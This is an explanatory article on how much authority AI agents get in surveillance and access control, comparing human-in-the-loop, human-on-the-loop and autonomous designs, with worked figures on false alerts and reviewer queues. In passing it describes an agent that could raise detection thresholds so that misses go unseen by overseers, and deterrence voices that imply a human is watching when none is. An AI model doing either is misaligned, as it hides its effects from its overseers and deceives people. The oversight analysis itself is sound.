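# Human oversight of AI agents in physical security: human in the loop or AI in the loop

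## What do AI agents decide in surveillance and access control?

Physical security is the protection of people, buildings and property from intrusion, theft and violence. Surveillance systems record and analyze what cameras and other sensors detect, and access control systems lock and unlock doors depending on who wants to come in. These systems do most of the routine work, but people have traditionally made the judgments. A guard in a control room watches the screens, looks into alarms and decides whether to send someone. Companies now sell AI agents that take over parts of this job. These agents are software that interprets sensor data, chooses a response and can carry it out through other systems, for instance by speaking through a loudspeaker, locking a door or calling the police.

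AI monitoring is appealing in large buildings because cameras far outnumber the people watching them. When thieves took more than $100 million worth of jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, the museum's cameras recorded the theft, but nobody was watching that feed live. The official inquiry, as described in Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward*, found that the control room had too few screens to show every camera at once and that guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right one. Police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves had fled. Several security executives said afterwards that AI could have stopped the theft. Many of them sell it, but they were right that the museum's live monitoring was inadequate.

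### One alarm, from sensor to audit

Suppose someone forces the back door of a warehouse at 2 a.m. A magnetic contact in the door frame opens, and a camera above the door keeps recording. This is sensing, which has not needed a person for decades. The next step is detection, where software interprets the raw signals. The access control system recorded the door opening but no valid badge or press of the exit button, so it registers "door forced open". Software on the camera may separately register a person. The result goes to the control room as an alert.

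A busy control room gets many alarms, and software can rank them by type, place and hour, so that a forced-door alarm at a vault goes ahead of one in a lobby. According to Security Magazine's *The Evolution of Automation in the Command Center*, the industry standard UL 1981 covers how alarms should appear to operators, how to assign priorities and what to keep for auditing.

The next stage is review, in which a person confirms or cancels the alert, usually by looking at the video. Agents have changed this stage the most. *Human and Tech Collaboration*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, contrasts a bare notice such as "Door forced at main entrance" with an agent that analyzes the video, checks signals from other systems and considers the location and time. The agent then either handles the event itself or passes it to a person along with the context it has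 gathered. At the warehouse, that could mean matching the door alarm to the camera above it and finding either a delivery driver with a trolley or a man with a crowbar.

In *How Agentic AI Security Solves the Scale Problem in Physical Security*, Ashok (2026), who works for Ambient.ai, says the company's software automatically clears 95% of door sensor alerts. The figure measures how many alerts were closed, but not how many of those were real break-ins, which is the number a warehouse owner would most want.

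If the alert stands, a person or a system must choose a response and carry it out. The options range from watching a little longer to dispatch, which means sending guards or police in response to an alert. Cobalt AI's *GSOC Modernization with AI Handlers*, another vendor's description, gives examples in which software investigates door alarms and starts the response. In one, it finds that an object is propping a door open and escalates the event, and a guard goes to the door. In another, it traces a forced-door alarm to a faulty exit device and opens a repair ticket. A repair ticket is easier to automate than a police dispatch, since an unnecessary ticket only wastes an hour of a locksmith's time.

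The last stage is the audit, when people reconstruct what happened and why. Software can help with this. *What's New in Ambient Platform* (Barra, 2026) describes an agent that watches every camera and builds incident cases in minutes. When an agent has taken several steps by itself, an investigator has to find the step that failed, and the agent's own summary is a poor substitute for a log. Sam Tyner-Monroe, of the law and consulting firm Manatt, told Security Management that finding the failed step takes good logging, meaning time-stamped records that nobody can alter afterwards.

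Vendors offer to automate every stage. The buyer chooses separately whether a person must still approve a decision before the system acts on it, an arrangement known as "human in the loop".

### Rules, detectors and agents

The word "AI" on a security product can mean very different things, and it helps to separate three generations of system.

The oldest systems run on fixed rules. A motion alarm goes off when enough pixels change between one video frame and the next, and a door opens if the badge number is on the list. The alarm system doesn't identify what caused the motion, so a swaying branch and a burglar produce the same alert. But anyone can read the rule and work out why the alarm went off.

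Trained detectors came next. Engineers train a neural network on many labeled images until it can pick out a person, a gun or a particular face. The detector can distinguish a person from a shadow, which removes many pointless alerts. It outputs a label and a score. It can detect a person in the loading bay, but it is not trained to determine whether that person belongs there.

Agents try to answer that further question by combining sources. The newest systems merge video with audio, text and access control logs, according to the Security Industry Association's *The Convergence of Vision, Intelligence and Agency* (2025). Many use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can describe a scene in words and compare it with a written instruction. An operator can therefore ask in plain English for, say, an alert when someone loiters near the back door after 9 p.m.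 The agent then acts on that rule, and it can follow a site's written procedures in the same way.

New generations of security technology mostly add to older ones rather than replace them. An AI agent that handles an alarm still depends on a magnetic contact and a person detector. If the detector misses an intruder, the agent may have nothing to assess.

Verkada, which makes cameras and alarms, sells one of the clearer examples of an agent that acts. Its earlier system, from about 2023, played a prerecorded message when it detected an intruder. The newer one adapts its messages to the person. Verkada's *Announcing AI-Powered Deterrence* (2025) gives an example in which a camera detects a person on a closed site and a speaker plays a message, written by the customer, saying that the site is private property. If the person stays, the system generates a new message that mentions their tank top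 and backpack and orders them to leave. A final warning follows. If the person still doesn't leave, the system raises an alarm, which can set off a siren, let someone talk to the intruder live through the speaker, call a list of contacts and send for the police. The customer chooses the triggers, such as a warning on first detection and an alarm after two minutes of loitering.

All of this comes from the vendor, whose accounts are not quite consistent about how much the software decides. Verkada staff told Security Management that the system makes a judgment call about the next step and can go as far as notifying law enforcement on its own. The product announcement seems to describe a sequence of steps that the customer sets in advance, with AI writing the wording for some of them. According to the announcement, human monitoring staff can also check the video after an alarm, before they call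 anyone. Neither account includes a figure for how often the system has warned off someone who was allowed to be there. In *AI-Powered Deterrence Now in Public Beta with New Capabilities* (2026), Verkada says it now varies the voice at random, partly to reinforce the impression of active monitoring. A person who hears the warning may well believe that a human is watching, even though there may be no one watching at that point.

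Josh Dempsey, a sales executive at the security company Interface Systems, wrote in SecurityInfoWatch's *When Access Control Gets a Brain* that the company's staged voice warnings went off 23,810 times across 29 sites and that 96% of these "threats" ended without a live specialist. That leaves roughly 950 for people to handle, which saves a lot of labor. But not all of them were necessarily threats, because someone who walks away after a recorded warning could be a thief or a person taking a short cut home.

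### Who gets through the door

Access control looks simpler than surveillance, because the decision is always whether to open the door. The basic check is of a credential, usually a badge or a phone. According to *Access control service*, a technical guide from the manufacturer Axis, software compares the credential's number with stored permissions to determine where and when the holder may enter. The weakness is that this check doesn't verify who is carrying the badge.

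Face recognition can fill that gap in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal for errors. Face verification checks whether a person is the badge holder. The software turns a live image into a string of numbers called a template, compares it with one stored template and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does this at airports, where a scanner compares the traveler's face with the photo on their ID, according to TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology*. Face identification searches a list for a person's identity. The software compares the live template with every template in a gallery and returns the best match, if any is close enough. In its PreCheck Touchless ID lanes, the TSA matches the live face against a gallery of photos that passengers have given the government. A shop that scans customers for known shoplifters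 also uses identification, but the people on its list did not volunteer to be there.

Identification is more likely than verification to produce a wrong match because it makes more comparisons. Suppose any single comparison has a probability *f* of wrongly matching two strangers. Verification makes one comparison, so its risk is *f*. Against a list of *N* people, if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in 10,000 and a list of 5,000 names, a passer-by who is not on the list has about a 39% chance of matching somebody. Operators of large lists therefore have to require a much closer match.

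The EU's AI Act uses the same two terms. Its definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, treat verification as a one-to-one comparison and identification as a comparison with a database of individuals. But the Commission's examples count a face scanner at the entrance to a residential area as verification, even though it checks a reference database, because the residents agreed to register and knowingly present themselves. The legal label can therefore depend on whether the person took part, as well as on what the software computes.

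The software described so far only applies permissions that people set, but agents can also change those permissions through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands by which one program operates another. Door companies have started to open these interfaces to agents. Brivo, which sells cloud-based door systems, announced in May 2026 that it had rewritten its API documentation so that AI agents could build on the API. One of the new integrations it listed grants or revokes entry to a gym according to whether the member has paid. This integration does not need an agent at the moment of entry, because an agent may write the connection once and the system then applies a fixed rule.

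Other tools let the agent operate doors directly. Glama, a directory of software for AI agents, publishes code for Rhombus, another camera and door company, that lets an agent unlock a door by supplying the door's identifier. The same code can start or lift a lockdown, a preset plan that secures the doors of a whole site. It has no confirmation step, though the application running the agent could add one. The third-party tool documented in PyPI's *UniFi Access MCP Server* can change more, including issuing and revoking badges and rewriting each door's schedule, but it requires a preview and then a confirmation for every change. That protects the building only if a person, not the agent, confirms the change. Brivo also has a voice assistant that locks down a site on an administrator's spoken command. Brivo (2025) advertises both immediate execution and a confirmation beforehand, which conflict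 in an emergency.

Changing a permission is in one respect more serious than opening a door. Someone may notice an unlocked door, but the system applies a wrong schedule entry at every later badge read, admitting or refusing people with no further decision for anyone to review.

### Errors, and what they do

Security systems make two kinds of error, false alerts and misses. A false alert is one raised for an incident that did not happen. A miss is a real incident that raises no alert, or whose alert a reviewer or an agent dismisses. Which error is more common depends partly on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert.

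In a hypothetical example, a camera system examines 1,000 clips in a night, 10 of which show a real intruder. With the alert threshold at 0.6, it raises 40 alerts, of which eight are true and 32 are false, and it misses two intruders. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 20%. With the threshold at 0.9, it raises only 10 alerts, of which six are true. Precision rises to 60% and the night shift has fewer false alerts to check, but the system now misses four intruders. Real systems face the same trade-off between false alerts and missed intruders, and no threshold eliminates both unless the detector itself improves.

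The installer usually sets the confidence threshold, but an agent may be able to change it too. Boost.space's *Rhombus Security and IoT Solutions* lists commands for changing a camera's confidence threshold, rebooting the camera and unlocking a door. An agent told to reduce nuisance alerts could raise the threshold, and the extra missed detections would not appear on anyone's screen.

Office software such as a spam filter also produces false alerts and misses, but a user who finds a good message in the junk folder can move it back. In a building, errors affect people and equipment, often before anyone can undo them. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender, quoted in *AI agents in physical security*, says the result can be "a locked door, a blind camera" or a loss of coverage during an incident. He was discussing agents that defend cameras and door controllers against hackers, where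 cutting off a suspect device is a normal response. In an office network, that disrupts someone's work for an afternoon, but in a building the device may be the only camera on a stairwell or the controller that lets people through a door.

One error can also lead to others. Suppose the figure at the warehouse is a cleaner whose badge failed because the reader was faulty. The agent classifies the cleaner as an intruder and issues a warning. The cleaner stays to finish the job, and the agent treats this as defiance and calls the police. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but they all follow from the failed badge reading.

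Dispatch raises the stakes most, because in many countries the police who respond carry guns. A detector that mistakes an umbrella for a rifle makes the same technical error as one that mislabels a holiday photo, but the officers sent in response arrive expecting a gunman.

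## What do "human in the loop" and "AI in the loop" mean, and who argues for each?

A security company that promises a "human in the loop" may mean that a guard makes the decisions with some help from software, or that the software makes them and a guard approves them. A buyer who doesn't ask which may find out only when something goes wrong.

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) gave the two arrangements separate names. They define a human-in-the-loop system as one in which the AI controls the decision and people correct or guide it. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person controls the decision and the AI assists. Their example of the first is a video recommendation service. A person can correct an unsuitable choice, and the AI takes the correction into account but still chooses what to show next. Their example of the second is a doctor who prescribes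 oral steroids for a knee injury. Software flags the patient's diabetes, and the doctor either changes the prescription or keeps it because the patient is in acute pain. The doctor would treat the patient even without the software, whereas the video recommendations depend on the AI.

They list three differences between the arrangements: control, the source of bias and the method of evaluation. Control is the main one. A human-in-the-loop system is usually an autonomous agent that sometimes asks people for help, while AI in the loop adds AI to a decision process that people already run.

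In their summary, human-in-the-loop systems are mainly exposed to bias in the historical data and expert knowledge that went into the model. AI-in-the-loop systems have that problem too, plus the biases of the people who interpret the output. In a control room, for example, a guard who already distrusts the night cleaner might read an ambiguous label on the screen as confirmation. Their account is slightly inconsistent, because elsewhere they put more weight on the human advisers' own biases in human-in-the-loop systems.

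For a buyer, the most useful difference is in how the two are evaluated. Engineers usually judge a human-in-the-loop system by the model's scores, such as accuracy and precision. Natarajan and colleagues argue that an AI-in-the-loop system should also be judged by whether people reach better outcomes with the AI than without it. A detector with excellent precision could still make guards worse at their job if they stopped looking at anything it hadn't flagged. The argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment, so it helps classify systems but doesn't establish which arrangement is safer.

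They also think one arrangement can sit inside the other. Automation with human correction suits narrow, well-defined tasks, while the broader task around them is better led by a person with AI help. In medicine, checking whether two drugs interact is a narrow task and diagnosing a patient is a broad one. At the warehouse with the forced back door, the narrow task is working out whether a faulty latch set off the alarm, and the broad one is deciding what to do about a stranger in the building. They class bank fraud detection as automation because the AI flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. Alarm review in a control room looks much the same.

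The boundary can also move after installation. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, point out that systems often start as assistants and that authority shifts toward the agent as it gains the ability to act. An agent that only summarizes video for a guard becomes a different kind of system once someone allows it to call the police, even if the guard's screen looks the same.

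### One phrase, several designs

People in the security industry often say "human in the loop" when they mean what Natarajan and colleagues call AI in the loop. For example, Securitas, which sells guarding and monitoring services, uses the phrase in *Keeping the human in the loop with AI in security* to mean that a trained professional makes the final decision and that the AI should deliver "a recommendation or an alert, not a directive". Reichman, who runs the security software company Ai-RGUS, uses it in the same way in *The Future of Decision Making in Security*, describing AI that filters and presents information so that operators can check it and decide.

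Motorola Solutions uses "in the loop" for nearly the opposite design. Its sponsored article in Security Today, *How Agentic AI Will Shape the Autonomous SOC at Scale* (2026), describes an agent that judges whether an incident is genuine and starts the response itself. (SOC stands for security operations center, the control room.) People can see the agent's reasoning and override it, which supposedly keeps them "firmly in the loop". This arrangement is usually called human on the loop, because the AI acts without approval while a person supervises and can step in.

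ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection for existing cameras, comes closest to Natarajan and colleagues' definition. It advertises a "human-in-the-loop process" in *AI-Powered. Human-Driven*. According to its 2026 description of its operations center, the software raises an alert when it detects an apparent firearm, and an analyst must confirm the alert before the center contacts 911.

Researchers, like vendors, define "human in the loop" inconsistently. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study of public attitudes, defines it as a person keeping the main authority to decide, which reverses the definition in Natarajan and colleagues. European guidelines from 2019, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, define it as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle. That definition could cover both a guard who approves an AI agent's actions and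 a guard who can cancel them.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces some of this confusion to two meanings of "loop". If a colleague keeps you in the loop, you are told what is going on but usually don't have to act. In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machinery. A vendor can therefore put a person in the loop in the first sense while the customer assumes the second, which Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They find the distinction in Natarajan and colleagues useful but would prefer to drop the loop metaphor, including versions that put the computer in the loop instead. They advise readers who meet the phrase to ask what effect the person has on the decision and whether there is evidence for it.

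### Four questions about a forced door

That advice is easier to follow with more specific questions. Most real systems can be classified by asking who starts the inquiry, who has the final say, what happens if nobody answers, and whether anyone can undo the action.

The third question is probably the most revealing, and vendors seldom answer it in their marketing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their whole classification on a similar point. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person, and as on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. An older scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. The two might look almost identical on a guard's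 screen, with a video clip and two buttons. But if the guard is away, the level 5 system does nothing, while the level 6 system calls the police when the time runs out.

The gate test cannot distinguish human in the loop from AI in the loop. Baum and Laux count a judge who consults a risk score as a human in the loop, because no one can be sentenced without the judge, whereas Natarajan and colleagues would call the same arrangement AI in the loop. Asking who starts and leads the inquiry distinguishes them.

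Take the forced door at the warehouse again, with a call to the police as the response under consideration.

| Arrangement | Who starts the inquiry? | Who has the final say? | What if nobody answers? | Can anyone undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the loop | The guard sees the alarm and asks the software for video and badge records | The guard | Nobody calls the police | There is nothing to undo until the guard calls |
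| Human in the loop | The agent investigates and proposes a call | The guard, who approves or cancels | The proposal waits | There is nothing to undo until the guard approves |
| Human on the loop | The agent investigates and announces a call in 30 seconds | The agent, unless the guard cancels | The police come | The guard can cancel the call, or try to recall the police before they arrive |
| Full autonomy | The agent investigates and calls | The agent | The police come | Only if someone happens to notice in time |

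The last column depends on the action as much as on the arrangement. A guard can cancel an unnecessary repair ticket the next morning, so human on the loop has little downside there. A locked door takes seconds to unlock, which is harmless unless someone needs to get out during those seconds. If the agent calls the police, the guard can correct it only until about the time the officers reach the building.

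The same agent could operate in any row of the table. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or before it takes a consequential action. The agent therefore has to recognize which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

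Actual products tend to combine these arrangements. *Autonomous GSOC* (Farronato, 2026) describes a design in which software from Ambient.ai clears false door-forced alarms before a person sees them. Suspicious behavior goes to an operator for review, and decisions about evacuations, medical emergencies and law enforcement always go through people. The warehouse alarm could therefore pass through two arrangements in a minute. The software would decide alone whether the alarm was false, and a person would get involved only if it decided the alarm was real.

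Securitas has the same mixture, although it doesn't present it that way. It aims for "100% human-controlled decision-making" and also wants automation to cut 100 unnecessary alerts to five critical ones. The software closes the other 95 alerts without a guard's decision, so if one of them is a break-in, no guard has a chance to catch it. It makes more sense to ask the four questions about each decision, including the decision to close an alert, than about a whole product.

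### The case for a human decision

The best argument for requiring a person's approval is that mistakes are certain to happen. Martin Zugec of Bitdefender, quoted in *AI agents in physical security*, says that AI agents and humans will both make mistakes and that designers should plan for failure as a certainty. If so, it makes sense to require approval for the actions that are hardest to reverse. Evgeny Goncharov of Kaspersky adds in the same article that aggressive automated responses could isolate devices and interrupt services for no reason. Goncharov also says that most organizations have AI support a human decision instead of acting alone.

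Both men work for cybersecurity companies and had hackers in mind. Their argument carries over to intruders fairly well, because a door locked by mistake has the same effect whether the agent was responding to a hacker or an intruder. But Zugec says full autonomy remains out of reach because sites lack clean inventories and documented systems, not because the AI is incapable. A site that fixed those things would have a weaker reason to insist on human approval.

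Securitas makes its case with a story in which a plastic bag blows onto a data center's roof at 11 p.m., the AI identifies it as a drone, and the site goes into lockdown while an automated message alerts the police. Securitas names no site or date, so the story is best read as an illustration. It is a good argument against full autonomy but a weak one against human on the loop, since a guard with 30 seconds to cancel could also have looked at the roof camera and seen a bag.

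A stronger point is that the right response often depends on why someone is there. In *What still requires human judgement in the age of AI-driven security systems*, Kurt Takahashi, chief executive of the remote monitoring company Netwatch, argues that AI can pick out unusual behavior but doesn't grasp intent or real-world consequences. The article gives the example of a person loitering at a perimeter, who might be a driver waiting for clearance, a maintenance worker or a threat. ASIS International's *From Guards to Guardians* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a system flags someone at 3:42 a.m. who keeps approaching a side entrance and retreating in the rain. The analyst watches the video, checks the access logs and concludes that the person is probably looking for shelter. It is also the third such incident in ten days, so the next morning a manager arranges better lighting and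 moves a camera. One of that article's two authors works for Allied Universal, a guard company.

Jason Crawforth, founder of the company SWEAR, says in the asmag article that quotes Takahashi that people must decide what evidence is sufficient and what risks are acceptable. On this view, an agent shouldn't decide by itself whether to send armed officers to someone, however accurate it is, because that person is entitled to a decision that somebody will answer for.

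### The case for supervision

The opposing case is that human approval is often not an effective check. Steve Tidwell, who manages threats for the aerospace and defense industry, argued this in 2026 in ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*. When an agent processes thousands of data points a second, he says, a person who reviews its decisions one by one becomes a "rubber stamp". He argues that reviewers assume the machine reasoned better than they could, and the company believes it has a safeguard when it has mostly added delay. He proposes "human on the loop" instead, where people audit the agent's rules and limits.

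The examples come from manufacturing, such as a 0.05 mm deviation buried in an agent's 10,000-line log. Nobody could reliably spot that, but a guard can watch a ten-second clip of a door, so the argument applies less directly to alarm review. Tidwell also requires more human approval than the slogan suggests. New agents need explicit approval for every recommendation, and a supervisor must confirm an agent's authority when it attempts something unusual.

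Jordan Hill, co-founder of the security software company HiveWatch, applies the case to control rooms. In *Human and Tech Collaboration*, published by ASIS International, Hill proposes that AI handle the 90 percent of situations that follow established patterns, but gives no source for that figure. People would handle exceptions and ethical judgments, keep final accountability, and adjust the thresholds at which the AI must request human help. Hill also warns that companies that use AI purely to cut staff risk catastrophic failures, and says agents should earn their autonomy step by step.

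*Solving Response With Agentic AI* (Marsh, 2025) gives the strongest version of the argument from speed. Marsh argues that most AI tools leave a person to verify each alert, so a site gets "a smarter queue, not a faster response". An agent can check the video, warn the intruder through a loudspeaker and notify the site's contacts at the same time, and it can do this on every camera at once. Marsh is an executive at Robotic Assistance Devices, which sells such systems.

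If agents are to earn autonomy, someone has to decide when they have earned it. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may show that a decision is safe to automate. That is reasonable if the reviewers were paying attention, but if they had started approving actions without checking them, their record would look the same. The company would then stop requiring human approval for decisions that nobody had been checking.

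It might be safer to set the limits in advance and test them. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried this with the moderation of online comments in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules marking the comments on which a model could be trusted, and the model's decisions took effect only on those comments. The rules made the model more precise than it was alone. When the model was trained on data from the same community, the combination also beat keyword rules without AI. When it was trained on different data, the workers' rules still improved its results, but not enough to match keyword rules without AI.

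A security manager could write similar rules, such as letting the agent close door alarms at the loading bay between 6 and 8 a.m. when the video shows a delivery. The experiment only partly supports this idea, because a wrongly hidden comment does little harm and the moderation system could ignore comments that its rules didn't cover. A warehouse would have to send alarms outside the rules to a person. The result with the unfamiliar data also suggests that rules copied from one site may work less well at another.

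### What each side has to assume

The positions people take match what they sell fairly closely. Securitas, Allied Universal and Netwatch sell human guarding or monitoring and want a person to decide. Motorola Solutions, HiveWatch and Robotic Assistance Devices sell software that takes over some of the reviewing and want people to supervise it. Exceptions include Tidwell, who has no product in the article, and executives at Genetec and Milestone. Both companies sell video management software, but their executives said in *AI and the human touch* that people should keep an essential role. These commercial interests don't make either side wrong, but both sides mostly assert their premises without supporting them.

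The two positions rest on different assumptions about who is accountable for an agent's actions, which is a separate question from who is legally liable. Supporters of a human decision assume that the person who approves an action can answer for it. That person needs enough information, time and authority to refuse, because otherwise the company has only put a guard there to take the blame. Supporters of supervision need someone else to answer for the action, presumably whoever set the agent's limits, even though that person may not have been watching when the agent called the police.

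Advocates of a human in the loop also assume that guards know relevant things the software doesn't, but some of that knowledge is already in records. Farronato gives the example of a technician kneeling at a data center fence, which is normal during a scheduled maintenance window and suspicious overnight with no work order. An agent with access to the maintenance schedule could tell those apart, perhaps better than a guard who had not read it. But a guard who recognizes the technician, or remembers that the gate has been sticking all week, has information that may not be in any system. How often such information is decisive would vary a lot from site to site.

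Both sides also need people to pay attention, and both admit that attention can fail. Securitas describes complacency as the ultimate challenge in pairing people with AI, which is similar to Tidwell's worry about rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux say that a person who clicks "approve" without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They also point out that people on the loop must stay vigilant over a process they aren't shaping, which can make effective oversight harder. If guards can't concentrate on individual alerts for a whole shift, it isn't obvious that they will notice the one time an agent goes wrong. Tidwell would have them audit rules instead of watching a stream of decisions. That may well suit people better, but an audit would catch the error after the police had arrived.

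Finally, the argument from speed depends on human review taking more time than a site can spare. ZeroEyes says its analysts verify alerts in as little as three to five seconds, with staff on duty around the clock. If that is typical, most of the delay Marsh describes comes from alerts waiting in a queue. The length of the queue depends on how many alerts arrive, how many are false and how many people check them.

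## How many alerts are false, and how many can one person check?

Real break-ins are rare, and harmless events that look like them happen all day. So even a detector that classifies almost every event correctly can raise alerts that are nearly all false. Whether one person can keep up with the alerts depends on how many arrive and how soon each one needs a response.

### Why most alerts are false when incidents are rare

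Three numbers determine precision, the share of alerts that are true. The first is the base rate *b*, the share of all events examined that are real incidents. The second is the detection rate *d*, the share of real incidents that raise an alert. The third is the false-alert rate *f*, the share of harmless events that raise one anyway. True alerts make up *b* × *d* of all events and false alerts make up (1 − *b*) × *f*, so:

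precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At a hypothetical site, the software examines 10,000 events a day, two of which are real incidents. It detects 95% of the real incidents and flags 2% of the harmless events. It therefore averages 1.9 true alerts and 200 false ones a day, a precision of just under 1%. The vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, because the software classifies 98% of events correctly, but software that never raised an alert would be 99.98% accurate.

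Even if the software caught every real incident, precision would still be only about 1%. Lowering the false-alert rate helps far more, because that rate applies to the 9,998 harmless events. Cutting it from 2% to 0.2% would leave 20 false alerts a day and raise precision to almost 9%. For half of the alerts to be true, the software would have to flag no more than about one in 5,000 harmless events.

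A better detector might achieve the cut to 0.2% without missing more incidents, but raising the threshold is cheaper. Suppose the software then detects only 80% of real incidents. The site gets 1.6 true alerts and 20 false ones a day, a precision of about 7%, and the reviewer has roughly a tenth as many alerts to check. False alerts fall by about 66,000 a year, but missed incidents rise from about 37 a year to 146. That's probably worthwhile if the incidents are propped-open doors. For guns in a school it would be very hard to defend, unless the reviewers had so many alerts that they were already overlooking the real ones.

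If there is almost nothing to find, precision will be low even when the false-alert rate is tiny. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations with live face recognition. The scans produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). These counts don't show whether nobody the police wanted walked past the cameras or the software missed those who did.

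Ordinary burglar alarms have the same problem. Between 90% and 99% of alarm calls to US police are false, according to an Urban Institute estimate quoted in *Ending the Era of False Alarms* (2025) by the Electronic Security Association, a trade body.

### From alerts to waiting time

A reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each alert can clear 80 an hour. The 200 or so alerts in the invented example would take about two and a half hours a day, which one person could manage. The harder problem is delay, since several alerts can arrive at once and some must then wait.

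If alerts arrive at random and review times also vary at random, queueing theory gives the average time from alert to decision as 1/(80 − arrivals per hour) hours for a single reviewer who can check an average of 80 alerts an hour. That is 3 minutes at 60 alerts an hour and 12 minutes at 75, so 25% more alerts make the average delay four times as long. The reviewer needs spare capacity to catch up when several alerts arrive close together, and at 75 an hour there is hardly any. At 79 the average delay is an hour, and at 80 or more the queue keeps growing.

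The formula can also be used to find how many alerts a reviewer can handle within a target response time. If a site wants decisions within a minute on average, it can send its reviewer at most 20 alerts an hour. That person would spend 15 minutes of each hour reviewing and would look idle for the other 45 to anyone trying to cut costs.

Some alerts also take much longer than the average. Even under the formula's assumptions, one in 20 takes more than three times the average, which means over 9 minutes at 60 alerts an hour. Real alerts are more clustered than the formula assumes, because a storm or the end of a school day can set off many cameras at once. If 120 alerts arrive in one hour and the rate then drops back to 60, the reviewer ends the busy hour with 40 alerts waiting, and the last of them won't get a decision for half an hour. The backlog takes two more hours to clear because the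 reviewer reduces it by only 20 alerts an hour. An alert about a break-in during the storm waits in the same queue unless the software ranks it higher.

During its film festival in May 2024, Cannes had more video alarms than one officer per shift could check. A French law of 2023 let public bodies test software at large gatherings to detect set events in live video, such as a person in a forbidden zone or an abandoned bag. The town connected 17 cameras and assigned one municipal police officer per shift, round the clock, to review the alarms. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the official Comité d'évaluation, reports that the system raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days. The officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene.

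That is roughly 119 alarms an hour, of which the officers handled 82, or one every 44 seconds if they did nothing else. Nearly a third went unhandled. The gun detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, and it missed some of the guns that police officers were wearing.

For later events that year, the town chose better-placed cameras, spent longer on settings with the supplier and raised the alert threshold to reduce the officers' workload. The officers were much happier. The software also detected soldiers' rifles this time, so a higher threshold need not worsen detection overall if other things improve too. Across all the events, only one alert led officers to check something in person, a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

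### What counts as a true alert

Published precision figures are hard to compare because operators mean different things by "true". The Comité d'évaluation separates technical false positives, where the software is wrong, from operational ones, where it correctly detects something that nobody needs to know about. Operational false positives include a maintenance worker detected in a forbidden zone on the railway tracks, and a suitcase that looks abandoned because its owner is standing just out of shot.

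The committee's figures for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris differ widely between RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and SNCF, the national railway.

| Operator and period | Alerts | Technically true | Useful to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 1,569 | 14 passed to the security control post |
| SNCF, abandoned objects only, Olympics | 270 | 102 | 21 judged relevant |
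| Paris police, Paralympics | 431 | 386 | 55 led the command room to act |

RATP could report a precision of 75% or 0.7% from the same alerts. It attributes the difference to the unusual number of security staff already in the stations, who presumably could see what the cameras were flagging. That explanation is fair, so the 0.7% may understate the system's value on an ordinary night. SNCF's difference arose because 81 of the 102 objects that the software correctly identified as unattended were cleaning equipment.

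The number of useful alerts also depends on how "useful" is defined. The Paris police counted 55 detections that led to some action, but the committee credits the software with only one police intervention in response to a risk that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The number of alerts depends as much on the settings as on the software. RATP ran about 300 camera feeds at a time during the Olympics and got around 100 alerts a day, while Cannes got almost 2,900 a day from its 17 cameras. RATP had calibrated its system for ten days beforehand. It had also set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software raised no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. A low number of alerts can mean that the system is well adjusted or that it is missing events.

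To tell which, someone would have to count the misses, and the operators rarely did. Finding a miss means having people watch the same footage without the software's help, or staging an incident and seeing whether an alert follows. The committee asked several times for checks on samples of footage, but only some operators made them, and only occasionally. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site, the software detected two police patrols entering a forbidden zone. Nobody checked whether other patrols had been there until the committee asked, and the police then found that there had been only those two. The check took little effort and was informative, but two patrols are too few to learn much about the miss rate. France's upper house, the Sénat, later judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it.

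Transport for London ran a longer trial, from October 2022 to September 2023, at Willesden Green, a small Underground station. The software sent alerts to the station's supervisors, who could label them in one of three ways, according to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*. "Invalid" meant that the software was wrong. "Valid (action required)" meant that it was right and the supervisor had to act. "Valid (no action required)" covered cases such as a staff member using a restricted gate, which the French committee would call an operational false positive. The review gives no totals for these labels, so nobody can calculate the software's precision from it.

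According to the review, the system issued over 44,000 alerts. More than 26,000 were for fare evasion, sometimes over 300 in a day, and TfL had the system acknowledge those automatically. Over 19,000 alerts went to supervisors, about 55 a day. The totals for each type include simulations. For example, the system issued six weapons alerts in a year with no reported weapon, apparently because a police officer had walked around the closed station with a machete and a handgun to test it.

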